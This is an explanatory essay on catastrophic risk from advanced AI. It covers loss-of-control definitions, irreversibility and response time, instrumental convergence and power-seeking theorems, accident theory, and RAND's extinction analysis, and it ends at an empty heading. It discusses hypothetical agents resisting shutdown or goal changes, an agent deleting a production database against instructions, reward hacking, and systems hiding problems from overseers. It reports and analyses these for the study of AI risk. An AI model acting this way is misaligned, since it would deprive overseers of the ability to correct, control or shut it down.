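# Irreversibility and Speed in Catastrophic Risk from Advanced AI

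## Catastrophe, irreversibility, speed, access and intent

Catastrophic risk from advanced AI is the possibility that AI systems will cause, or help people cause, harm on the scale of a whole society or larger. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised this worry before the technology existed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the scientific evidence. It has become a more practical concern since companies began to deploy AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves using software, accounts and other tools.

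Two claims recur in the debate. The first is that a system with enough capability and access can cause a catastrophe even if nobody intends harm. The second is that some harms happen so fast, or leave so little to rebuild from, that people never get the chance to correct the mistake that caused them. Some of the disagreement arises because writers use words such as "control" and "irreversible" to mean different things.

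### One deletion and its possible causes

Suppose a company that supplies medicines to hospitals uses an AI agent to keep its records. On a Friday evening, a manager tells the agent to clear out the old order database. She means a disused test copy but types the name of the live one. The agent has permission to delete files in either without approval. Within four minutes it has deleted the live records and their backups, and by Saturday hospitals are waiting for deliveries that nobody can trace.

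The agent's capability is what it can do if it tries or if someone directs it to, in this case finding and deleting thousands of files across several machines. Its access is the tools, resources and permissions through which it can affect the world. An equally capable agent with read-only permission would have returned an error message to the manager instead of deleting the files. A much cruder program with full permissions could have done the same damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues more generally that broad access and poor oversight can give even a limited model a lot of influence.

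Nobody in the story wanted hospitals to run short, so there was no malice, in the sense of wanting harm for its own sake. The agent didn't fail either, since it did what the manager told it to do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies accident analysis from safety-critical industries to AI, and notes that a hazard can arise even when every AI in a system operates exactly as its developers trained it.

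Small changes to the story would change how we classify it. If the manager had typed the right name and the agent had confused the two databases, that would be a pure malfunction, a failure that involves no misaligned goal. If training had rewarded the agent for cutting storage costs and it deleted live records to do so, that would be misalignment, because the system would be pursuing a goal that its developers and users did not intend, even if it had no hostility toward hospitals. If an employee with a grudge had typed the command, the employee would have acted maliciously and the agent would have worked correctly. The hospitals' shelves would be equally empty in every version, but the remedies would differ. A confirmation prompt might have led the manager to notice the mistake, but it would not have stopped the employee.

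### Three parts of access, three degrees of lost control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide access into three parts. The deployment context is how people use a system and the setting they put it in. Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that the setting offers, such as an internet connection. Permissions are the authorisations to use them. For example, a system may be able to reach a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish any. In the medicine case, the context is record-keeping for a hospital supplier, the affordance is the connection to the live database and its backups, and the permission is the right to delete without approval.

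The risk from an AI system depends as much on its use as on its setting. Transcribing old documents for an army carries a different risk from helping the same army choose targets. Stix and colleagues count a context as high-stakes when malfunctions there would do severe damage and would be likely to spread because of complexity or a short time to respond. They advise governments to work on context, affordances and permissions first, because researchers have not agreed on which capabilities, at what level, would let a system escape control.

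The same study offers a taxonomy of loss of control, the situation in which people can no longer direct, limit or stop an AI system. It places events on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. Three degrees follow:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain.
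- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers events of maximum severity that are also permanent, above all human extinction.

The accidental deletion at the medicine company would most likely count as a deviation, which Stix and colleagues do not consider loss of control proper.

To draw the boundaries, the study reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. It placed those estimates on a logarithmic scale from 0 (one dollar) to 100 (550 trillion dollars). Deviation ends at about 1.4 billion dollars, a figure adapted from a threshold the US government used in 2011 to mark events of national importance. Eight of the twelve scenarios fell in the bounded range, and the other four were all extinction scenarios.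 The study acknowledges that extinction scenarios may be overrepresented because their damage is unusually easy to estimate.

The taxonomy is useful for separating a nuisance from a disaster, but it is weaker on permanence. Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes. Every scenario therefore gets the same score on both, and the chart cannot show a small harm that lasts forever or an enormous one that ends quickly. Persistence also differs from irreversibility. They compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which leaves the fallen ones down. The deletion at the medicine company stopped by itself after four minutes, but the persistence axis does not measure whether the records could be recovered.

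### Must lost control stay lost?

Official definitions disagree on whether a loss of control must be irreversible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett and colleagues quote, describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require that the loss last. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report was much stricter, requiring "no clear path to regaining control", and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from the same year, used almost the same words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", which clearly includes some losses that people could reverse. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is less strict still and requires only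 that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system.

Stix and colleagues discuss a recent incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. Read literally, the EU definition counts this as a loss of control, but the 2025 international definition does not, because people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU's drafters meant to include such incidents, since the Code lists loss of control among risks with a significant effect on the whole European market. Still, people who agree on the facts of the incident can disagree about whether AI has already escaped human control because they use different definitions.

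According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss-of-control incidents, the founding literature on AI safety treated control as a threshold that a sufficiently capable system either has or has not crossed, while later work treats it as a matter of degree. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that much of the writing on the subject never defines being in control.

The 2026 wording is useful in practice because it separates cases that call for different preparation, as Gruetzemacher (2026) explains in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. Where regaining control is extremely costly, governments need plans for containing the system, removing the threat and recovering afterwards. Where it is impossible, only work done beforehand can help. Gruetzemacher also thinks that preparation can move a scenario from "impossible" to "extremely costly", for instance by giving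 people a physical means of quickly shutting down energy infrastructure. If he is right, irreversibility depends partly on what people built before the event. He also notes that humanity might survive a permanent loss of control, on the margins of a future it no longer shapes.

### The chance of disaster and the chance that it lasts

A harm is irreversible if there is no realistic way to recover what was lost. Mathematicians call this kind of condition an absorbing state, which a process can enter but not leave. A harm that takes a very long time to repair is not irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a civilisation might lie in ruins for centuries and still be able to recover, and that failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who calls a loss permanent therefore has to explain why no realistic way to recover remains.

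They count three permanent outcomes as existential: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. None of them follows automatically from a disaster, however large. So they split existential risk into parts:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent outcome, given catastrophe) + P(permanent outcome without catastrophe)

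"Catastrophe" in this formula means a specified disaster on the scale of civilisation. The formula includes the last term because a permanent outcome might occur without such a disaster, especially through gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as institutions come to depend on AI instead of them.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally likely futures, 100 contain an AI disaster, and 20 of those 100 end in permanent loss. In another 10, people permanently lose their influence without a disaster. The existential risk is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.01, or 3 per cent. Two forecasters who agree completely may therefore give different figures, 10 per cent if asked about catastrophe and 3 per cent if asked about existential risk. A forecaster who counts only the permanent losses that follow a disaster will say 2 per cent and miss a third of the existential risk.

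The split also makes it clear that total existential risk can fall even when a larger share of disasters proves permanent. Suppose a new safeguard prevents 60 of the 100 disasters, and people would have recovered from nearly all of those 60 anyway. Of the 40 that remain, 18 end in permanent loss. The chance that a disaster proves permanent has risen from 20 to 45 per cent, which looks alarming, but total existential risk has fallen from 30 futures in 1,000 to 28. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this effect and advise comparing the combined risk.

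The formula does not determine how large any of these probabilities is. Its inventors call it an accounting identity. It follows from the rules of probability, so it is true whatever the facts are, and it does not explain causes. It does keep evidence for one term from being mistaken for evidence for another. For example, a demonstration that AI could black out a continent would be evidence about the first term but almost none about the second.

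### Speed and the point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which no available action prevents the irreversible outcome, whether or not anyone notices it pass. Before that moment, somebody has to detect the problem, decide what to do and do it. Together these steps make up the response time, and correction fails when

time to detect + time to decide + time to act > time left before the point of no return

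with both sides counted from the start of the problem.

Suppose the medicine company's storage provider keeps deleted files for 72 hours before erasing them for good, and the agent finishes at six on Friday evening. If a clerk notices at eight on Saturday morning, the managers take two hours to decide and the engineers take six to restore the files, the records are back 22 hours after the agent finished. If Monday is a public holiday and nobody looks until eight on Tuesday morning, detection alone takes 86 hours. The agent acts at the same speed in both cases, but in the second the last copies are erased on Monday evening, before anyone notices.

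The company could protect itself by noticing the problem sooner or by paying the provider to keep files longer. It could also set an automatic limit on mass deletion, which would work even if nobody noticed the problem. Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and observe that such limits can act before people understand the problem. They separately discuss developers changing their systems faster than anyone can assess the changes and adapt the safeguards. This leaves people badly prepared, but it does not by itself take them past a point of no return.

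An AI system that actively evades control might shorten the time available to contain it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may not work if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Late detection would then leave responders with worse options as well as less time. Gruetzemacher thinks that some kinds of lost control could outpace human decision-making. Both are judgements about future systems, and neither source gives measured times.

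Speed and permanence are separate properties. The deletion took four minutes but was reversible for three days. A harm can also be slow and permanent. Casper and Mindermann (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that risks spread irreversibly once a developer releases a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Misuse of those copies might take years to appear, and by then nobody could recall them. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, expects that loss of control will more probably emerge gradually than all at once. This is only partly reassuring, because people may still recognise a slow harm too late to correct it.

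### Five views

People who think about these risks hold roughly five views, and some hold more than one. Some think catastrophe needs no ill intent, because a capable system with wide access and a wrong goal or a bad instruction is enough to cause it. Others think the worst outcomes require someone to intend them, since ordinary accidents tend to stop short of destroying everything. Some believe humanity will face a critical try, an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. Others disagree and expect mistakes to show up while they are still small enough to catch and correct. A fifth view is that control can be lost slowly and permanently, even if no one intends harm and nothing fails suddenly.

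Several of the disputed questions are factual: what AI systems were doing when they caused harm, whether harm can happen faster than people can respond, and whether small failures give enough warning of large ones. It is also unsettled what would make a loss impossible to undo, and how much the possibility of such a loss should affect decisions about AI before the facts are known.

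## The view that catastrophe needs no ill intent

People defend this view in two ways. Some expect an AI system to do enormous harm as a side effect of competently pursuing another goal. Others draw on the study of industrial accidents, where a system can fail disastrously even though every part does its job and no part has an objectionable goal.

### Competence with the wrong goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced systems would tend to keep themselves running, improve themselves and acquire resources, whatever goals their designers gave them. In the same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, warned against assuming that an AI will have human motives, which include hatred. He wrote that humans would fill only one tiny circle on a map of all possible minds. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's best-known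 line, that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these ideas into a general argument in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the popular version in 2015, when he said that the real risk from AI was competence, not malice. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example from *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because a trial on everyone is the fastest way to find a cure. It is pursuing the goal people gave it, without malice, but that goal left out everything else they cared about.

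Premise by premise, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI system could combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal.
2. Whatever the goal, more resources, continued operation and freedom from interference would usually help the system achieve it.
3. Capable systems will therefore tend to pursue those things.
4. Some systems will pursue them far enough to take what people need to live, or to end people's power to stop them.
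5. At least one such system will succeed.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary largely independently. A brilliant system could have the sole goal of calculating more digits of pi. Its intelligence would help it calculate them but give it no reason to stop.

Many different goals call for the same means. Suppose the medicine company has an agent whose only goal is to shorten delivery times. With more computing power, it could plan better routes. It can't shorten anything once someone has switched it off. If a manager changes its goal to saving fuel, deliveries will slow down, so the agent serves its present goal better if she can't make that change. An agent that started with the goal of saving fuel would also benefit from having more computing power, staying switched on and keeping its goal. Bostrom calls these convergent instrumental values. They are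 instrumental because they are useful for getting something else, and convergent because so many different goals lead to them.

The argument applies to people because they own most of the resources and are the main source of interference with an AI. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats. He adds that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

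### What the power-seeking theorem proves

For years this argument rested on examples, and critics suspected its supporters of reading human ambition into machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examined the question mathematically. It models an agent's world as a Markov decision process, which has a fixed set of states and actions that move the world from one state to another, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a score. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest total score.

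A small decision tree shows the idea. A technician is about to switch off the medicine company's filing agent, which could prevent this. The agent has two choices:

- Accept the shutdown. The agent is off, and this branch has no other outcome.
- Keep running. The agent then chooses between leaving the records sorted by hospital and leaving them sorted by date.

Suppose the three final outcomes, being off and the two filing orders, have scores of 10, 4 and 1, but we don't know which has which. There are six ways to assign the scores. In two of them, being off scores 10, so the best policy is to accept the shutdown. In the other four, one of the filing orders scores 10, so the best policy is to keep running. The particular scores make no difference as long as they are unequal. With 99 filing orders instead of two, accepting the shutdown would be best in only one of every hundred assignments.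 Nothing in the model represents a fear of death. Accepting the shutdown is usually not the best policy because it leads to only one outcome, while continuing to run can lead to any of the others.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version. It applies when two actions lead to separate sets of options, and the options after one action include a relabelled copy of all the options after the other. For any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its scores among the states favour the action with more options as favour the other action.

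Turner and colleagues define power, roughly, as the best score an agent can achieve from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If we draw each outcome's score at random between 0 and 1, an agent that is off can expect 1/2. An agent that can still choose between two filing orders can expect the larger of two random draws, which averages 2/3. Keeping options open therefore gives the agent more power, and it is also the best policy for most of the reassigned goals. They illustrate the result with Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive can lead to thousands of situations, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's scoring.

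"Most" refers to a count of reassigned scores that gives every reassignment equal weight, but developers don't assign scores at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and reply that it may still be hard to find one without a bad incentive to seek power.

They also acknowledge that the theorem covers only optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks some information is hidden from the agent. Gaining power is not always the best choice, and in one of their examples the action that gives the agent more power is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals. They conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but write that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents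 will seek power".

### From useful to catastrophic

In stating his thesis, Bostrom goes within one sentence from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to pursue. Gallow objects that just because something would help an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent is likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow get much of what he wants, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take and he would probably fail. An AI might be in the same position. If its only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would make you wait longer.

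Some supporters reply that a superintelligent system could acquire resources so easily that it would bother to do so. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is making an assumption about the agent's desires that the orthogonality thesis does not justify. This answer is only partly convincing, because the length of a delay and the chance of failure depend on a system's abilities, even though how much it minds the delay depends on its desires.

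Gallow then tests the thesis on terms that favour it, granting that an AI could have any desires at all. He draws the desires at random and asks what a rational agent with those desires would choose. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to choose either. With three or more actions, it is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, though the difference can be small. In one example, the probabilities of the three actions are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. When one choice leads to another, the agent also tends to keep its present desires and to choose actions that allow more choices later.

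The bias towards later choices resembles what Turner and colleagues found. Gallow imagines a game that offers a different prize each day. The agent can either take the prize and end the game or wait. With ten prizes and random desires, the chance that the agent likes the first one best is one in ten, so it will probably wait.

Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival or power. Suppose the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette after which, if it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible later choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. Getting rid of people might not preserve options, because other agents tend to create decisions, and a world without people might contain fewer decisions. He also points out that an action can be more likely than its rivals and still be very unlikely.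 If you ask someone for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine.

Gallow considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

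Thorstad argues that an agent can want power without being willing to do anything to get it. He says money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people who want some power want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because they value the welfare of people elsewhere at least a little. The argument for catastrophe therefore requires agents that care so much about power, or so little about people, that they would seek power even if this permanently disempowered humanity.

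Misalignment might produce such agents, but Thorstad thinks supporters of the argument have not shown that it would. A system that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or that values something else enough to outweigh it. He accepts that training can go wrong. One agent, rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But these were simple systems, and he expects models that understand human instructions to make fewer such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect all living people with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds.

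A chatbot's answer to the tumour question is weak evidence, because it shows only whether the model can recognise the morally right reply to a hypothetical question. The worry is about what an agent does when its task conflicts with the right action. The behaviour of agents in real incidents, including several in 2026, is more direct evidence of that.

One of Thorstad's two further objections to the theorem itself concerns how it counts outcomes. He also criticised the theorem in an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Suppose the single "off" state in the filing agent's decision tree is replaced with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a hundred harmless states among which the agent can wander forever, counting a different sheep in each. Dreamland then contains 100 of the 102 final outcomes, so by the theorem's own method most goals favour going there. If real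 agents behaved this way, engineers could remove the danger by giving every system a Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead notice that all sheep-counting is much the same, counting outcomes is also a poor guide to how it would treat shutdown.

His other objection is that reassigning an agent's values tells us little about the agent. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of shuffling his values favour a crime. The longer list doesn't make him more likely to have grown up to be a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values by shuffling them. Training doesn't assign an AI system's values that way either, so if it gives the system even a rough grasp of what matters to people, the number of terrible goals the system might have had is irrelevant.

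These objections weaken the counting argument more than the older one. An agent that wants shorter delivery times will find Dreamland as useless as being off, since it can't shorten deliveries from either. That conclusion follows from the agent's particular goal and doesn't require counting possible goals. The objection about shuffled values also depends on how well training works, and people who fear misalignment doubt that it works well. So the theorem does little to resolve the dispute over what goals training will produce and how strongly systems will hold them.

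Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two camps. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, the argument is weakest for systems with modest access and strongest for the systems that people fear most. Limiting what a system can reach would then both reduce the damage it could cause and keep it out of situations where power-seeking is most predictable.

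### When every part works

The other defence of the view does not assume a wrong goal. It builds on *Normal Accidents* (1984), which the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that systems are prone to unforeseen accidents when they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack to pause, improvise or substitute something else.

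Perrow called accidents "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants, because such accidents follow from the design, even if they are rare. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled, so when its departments interact in strange ways there is usually time to sort things out. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its operators mostly know what can go wrong. Adding alarms and backups to a nuclear plant may not solve the problem, since each adds more parts that can interact.

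Suppose the medicine company uses an AI agent to screen orders, and its hospitals use agents to place them. The screening agent holds any unusually large order until someone checks it. The hospitals' agents repeat an order if no confirmation arrives within ten minutes. One busy morning, confirmations run late. The hospitals' agents repeat their orders, the totals look unusually large, and the screening agent holds them. The holds delay more confirmations, so the hospitals' agents repeat more orders, and by noon the company has stopped supplying forty hospitals.

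Each rule was sensible, and each agent followed its rule. The accident came from how the rules combined, and the people who wrote one did not know about the other. Ten minutes was also too short for anyone to intervene. If the hospitals had kept two weeks of stock, the same interaction would have been a nuisance. Automated trading has produced comparable spirals in financial markets.

AI agents could make both of Perrow's conditions more common. They act quickly, so replacing a clerk with an agent can remove an hour of slack that nobody knew was protecting the company. They can also use many tools and respond to unfamiliar messages, so they have more ways to affect each other than conventional programs with fixed inputs. Neither effect is inevitable, because a company can give its agents longer deadlines and fewer connections.

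The safety engineer Nancy Leveson also looks for the causes of accidents in interactions, but treats safety as a problem of control. On her account, a system is safe while it stays within certain limits, called safety constraints, and an accident happens when the controls fail to keep it there. A controller might be a person, a program or an organisation. It needs a way to act on the process it controls, a way to observe the results, and an accurate picture of the process's current state. Every part can be working properly while the controller acts on an outdated picture. Leveson therefore looks for bad information, late feedback and instructions that are wrong for the moment, as well as broken parts.

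Barrett and colleagues adapt this method to systems that contain AI. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out how each could occur.

In the case of the medicine company's deleted order records, the loss is that hospitals run out of medicine, and the hazard is a supplier with no usable orders. A suitable constraint is that nobody may delete live records unless a separate copy exists. The deletion was an unsafe control action because it broke that constraint. The manager was mistaken about which database her command named, the agent's permission covered the backups as well as the originals, and no signal reached her before the deletion finished. Each of these gaps suggests a repair that doesn't require the agent to have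 different goals.

Barrett and colleagues explain that older methods of hazard analysis often miss such problems because those methods work best when analysts can trace a failure to a broken part, and when the parts behave predictably and don't learn. AI systems may violate both conditions. An AI may also occupy two positions in the diagram at once. The medicine company's agent, for example, controls the records while the manager controls the agent. A fault in her supervision can then cause the agent to mishandle the records.

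Perrow thought society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, because their accidents were both unavoidable and intolerable. But if Leveson is right that accidents come from inadequate control, better control can prevent them, at least in principle. It is unclear how far this applies to advanced AI. Barrett and colleagues analyse only a simple arrangement of controller and process, and have not yet fully covered systems with several AI agents, such as the hospitals' ordering loop, or systems that modify themselves. They say it is an open question whether the method would work for artificial general intelligence, and that there can be no evidence about this yet.

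Stix and colleagues use a similar idea to argue that solving alignment would not remove the danger. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could get them without help. Only a trigger is then needed, which could be misalignment or a pure malfunction, such as a bug or a misread instruction. Even if every system had the goals its developers intended, they argue, malfunctions might still occur occasionally because it is hard to rule them out in advance.

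This view is hard to dispute. The medicine company's agent had no unwanted goal when it deleted the records. Tests of a model's goals therefore can't replace monitoring, emergency plans and limits on the model's permissions, all of which Stix and colleagues recommend keeping in place for as long as the vulnerability lasts. But misalignment may be a more dangerous trigger than malfunction, because a system pursuing an unwanted goal, unlike one with a bug, might hide the problem from the engineers looking for it. Researchers disagree about which kind of failure to expect from more capable models, and the "Hot Mess" study of AI errors tried to answer that question by experiment.

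### From possible to likely

If a catastrophe can happen without malice, the absence of malice is no reason to feel safe. It is also no reason to expect a catastrophe. Thorstad sets out the argument about competent pursuit in a form he takes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on power-seeking AI. It has six premises, all concerning the period up to 2070:

- Building powerful systems that plan and act will become possible and affordable.
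- There will be strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
- Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
- This will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity.
- That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

In Carlsmith's original version, each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the overall probability is the product of the six premises' probabilities. Someone who gives each premise 80 per cent arrives at about 26 per cent, while someone who gives each 50 per cent arrives at less than 2 per cent. Both can agree that AI needs no malice to be dangerous, but that agreement doesn't help determine whose estimates are better.

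The argument from accidents has the same gap. Stix and colleagues think it highly likely that society will eventually face a threat of lost control, but they do not estimate how likely any particular scenario is. Almost any recurring chance of an accident adds up to near certainty over a long enough period, but the rate determines how long that takes. A constant 1 per cent chance each year becomes 63 per cent over a century, while a chance of one in ten thousand each year becomes 1 per cent. The rate may change as people learn from accidents or give AI systems wider permissions.

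An accident must also grow before it becomes a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that aircraft and industrial systems already fail, and that being able to fail does not show that AI is an exceptional threat. The failure would have to spread despite people's attempts to stop it, and the loss would be permanent only if the means of recovery also failed. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. Perrow's theory explains why accidents happen in complex, tightly coupled systems, but it does not imply that they will be enormous. The accident at Three Mile Island, for example, ruined a reactor but caused no known deaths.

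## The view that the worst outcomes need someone to intend them

People who hold this view accept that an accident with AI could kill a great many people, but doubt that it would kill everyone. An accident usually does its damage and stops, and the survivors repair what they can. They argue that extinction would require someone or something to keep working toward it. Many of them expect this to be a person, because some people already have hostile aims and AI could give them new ways to pursue them.

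### What it would take to kill everyone

The most detailed case comes from *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by the US research organisation RAND. Its lead author, Vermeer (2025), explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. The team counted only the death of the whole species as extinction. It asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try.

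The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet. They thought a nuclear war using every existing warhead would most likely leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too spread out. They also concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the team warned that this could change if AI models become part of the chain of decisions or gain unauthorised access to it. They were more worried about disease, though some communities would isolate themselves and be hard to infect. Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, but a deliberate industrial effort to heat the planet might not.

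A disease could kill almost everyone without causing extinction. If it killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people, 800,000 would still be alive. If 5,000 survivors were enough to rebuild the population, the disease would have to leave alive fewer than one person in 1.6 million to cause extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a broader category, events that kill "all or almost all" humans. This would probably include the disease with 800,000 survivors, but RAND would not call that extinction.

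If a disaster came in waves that each killed nine in ten of the people still alive, 8,000 people would remain after six waves. It would take a seventh to get below 5,000, and most accidents cause only one wave. Later waves would probably be less deadly, because the survivors would be the hardest people to reach, on islands or in remote valleys. They would also have time between waves to work out what was happening and respond. And the early waves would wreck the factories, power stations and transport that an attacker needed for the later ones.

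The RAND team therefore concluded that an AI would need four things:

- an objective to cause extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

If any of these were missing, the attempt would fail. The team judged extinction by AI immensely difficult but could not rule it out. Lesser disasters would require much less. The Sociable, a technology news site, summarises the report as saying that AI could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

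The obstacles make a single accident unlikely to cause extinction. But the team assumed that the AI would be trying to kill everyone, so it did not compare such a system with an equally capable one that didn't care whether people lived. The team inferred the first condition on the list from the difficulty of the task. An indifferent system could still satisfy that condition in effect if its ordinary activity kept up pressure on human survival for long enough.

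### Human intent and machine capability

The misuse argument is that a person can supply the intent. Sienicki and Sienicki cite a 2023 overview by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that already treated malicious use as one source of catastrophic risk, alongside competition and organisational failure.

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking concerns systems that combine three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power would let them do. In the misuse argument, the machine needs only the first property, because people can supply the planning and the understanding. Suppose a government wants to cripple a rival and has a model that is superb at cyber operations but never sets itself a goal. Officials choose the targets, decide when to act and keep the operation secret.

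Moving the planning from the machine to people doesn't remove the need for it, but it does affect when a catastrophe could happen and what can be done about it. If models become extremely capable before they become good at long-term planning, misuse could cause a catastrophe earlier than an autonomous system could. Governments also have long experience of policing people. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommends customer checks, stronger security and the detection of malicious use to counter intentional harm. For unintentional harm, Chin recommends clearer accountability and investigation of what went wrong.

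Two of Chin's historical cases, neither involving modern AI, help show what intent and capability each contribute. The computer worm Stuxnet reportedly disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The worm had no aims of its own and served those of its makers. In the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, the attacker had intent, expert knowledge and a sophisticated laboratory. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. AI might give similar knowledge to many more people who want to use it, which is a serious danger, but the attacks show that even a skilled and determined person can fall far short of causing mass death.

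Some people who doubt that AI will turn on humanity find the misuse argument persuasive. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, yet warns that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with software that has no autonomy. ABC News points out that even in RAND's disease scenario, people oversee and carry out the attack.

However, intent can be hard to judge from outside. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with research that would have made the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. It added that such research could also lead to better vaccines. The request alone doesn't show what the person wanted, so a company that screens for malice will sometimes turn away honest scientists or help someone who lies about their purpose.

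Broad and Metz note in *AI could possibly end humanity* that deterrence can work against intentional threats. They point out that nobody has used anthrax to end human life, even though several hostile states have long been suspected of having it. Deterrence depends on an attacker who fears retaliation, so it would do nothing to stop a malfunction and little to stop someone who wants to die.

Very few people want to kill everyone, including themselves. Most attackers want to win something, which requires them to survive. The misuse argument is therefore much stronger for catastrophe than for extinction. It may also be strong for a permanent loss of freedom, since a dictator could use AI to make a regime impossible to overthrow. But the dictator would intend to hold power, and might never think about everyone else permanently losing their freedom.

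### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

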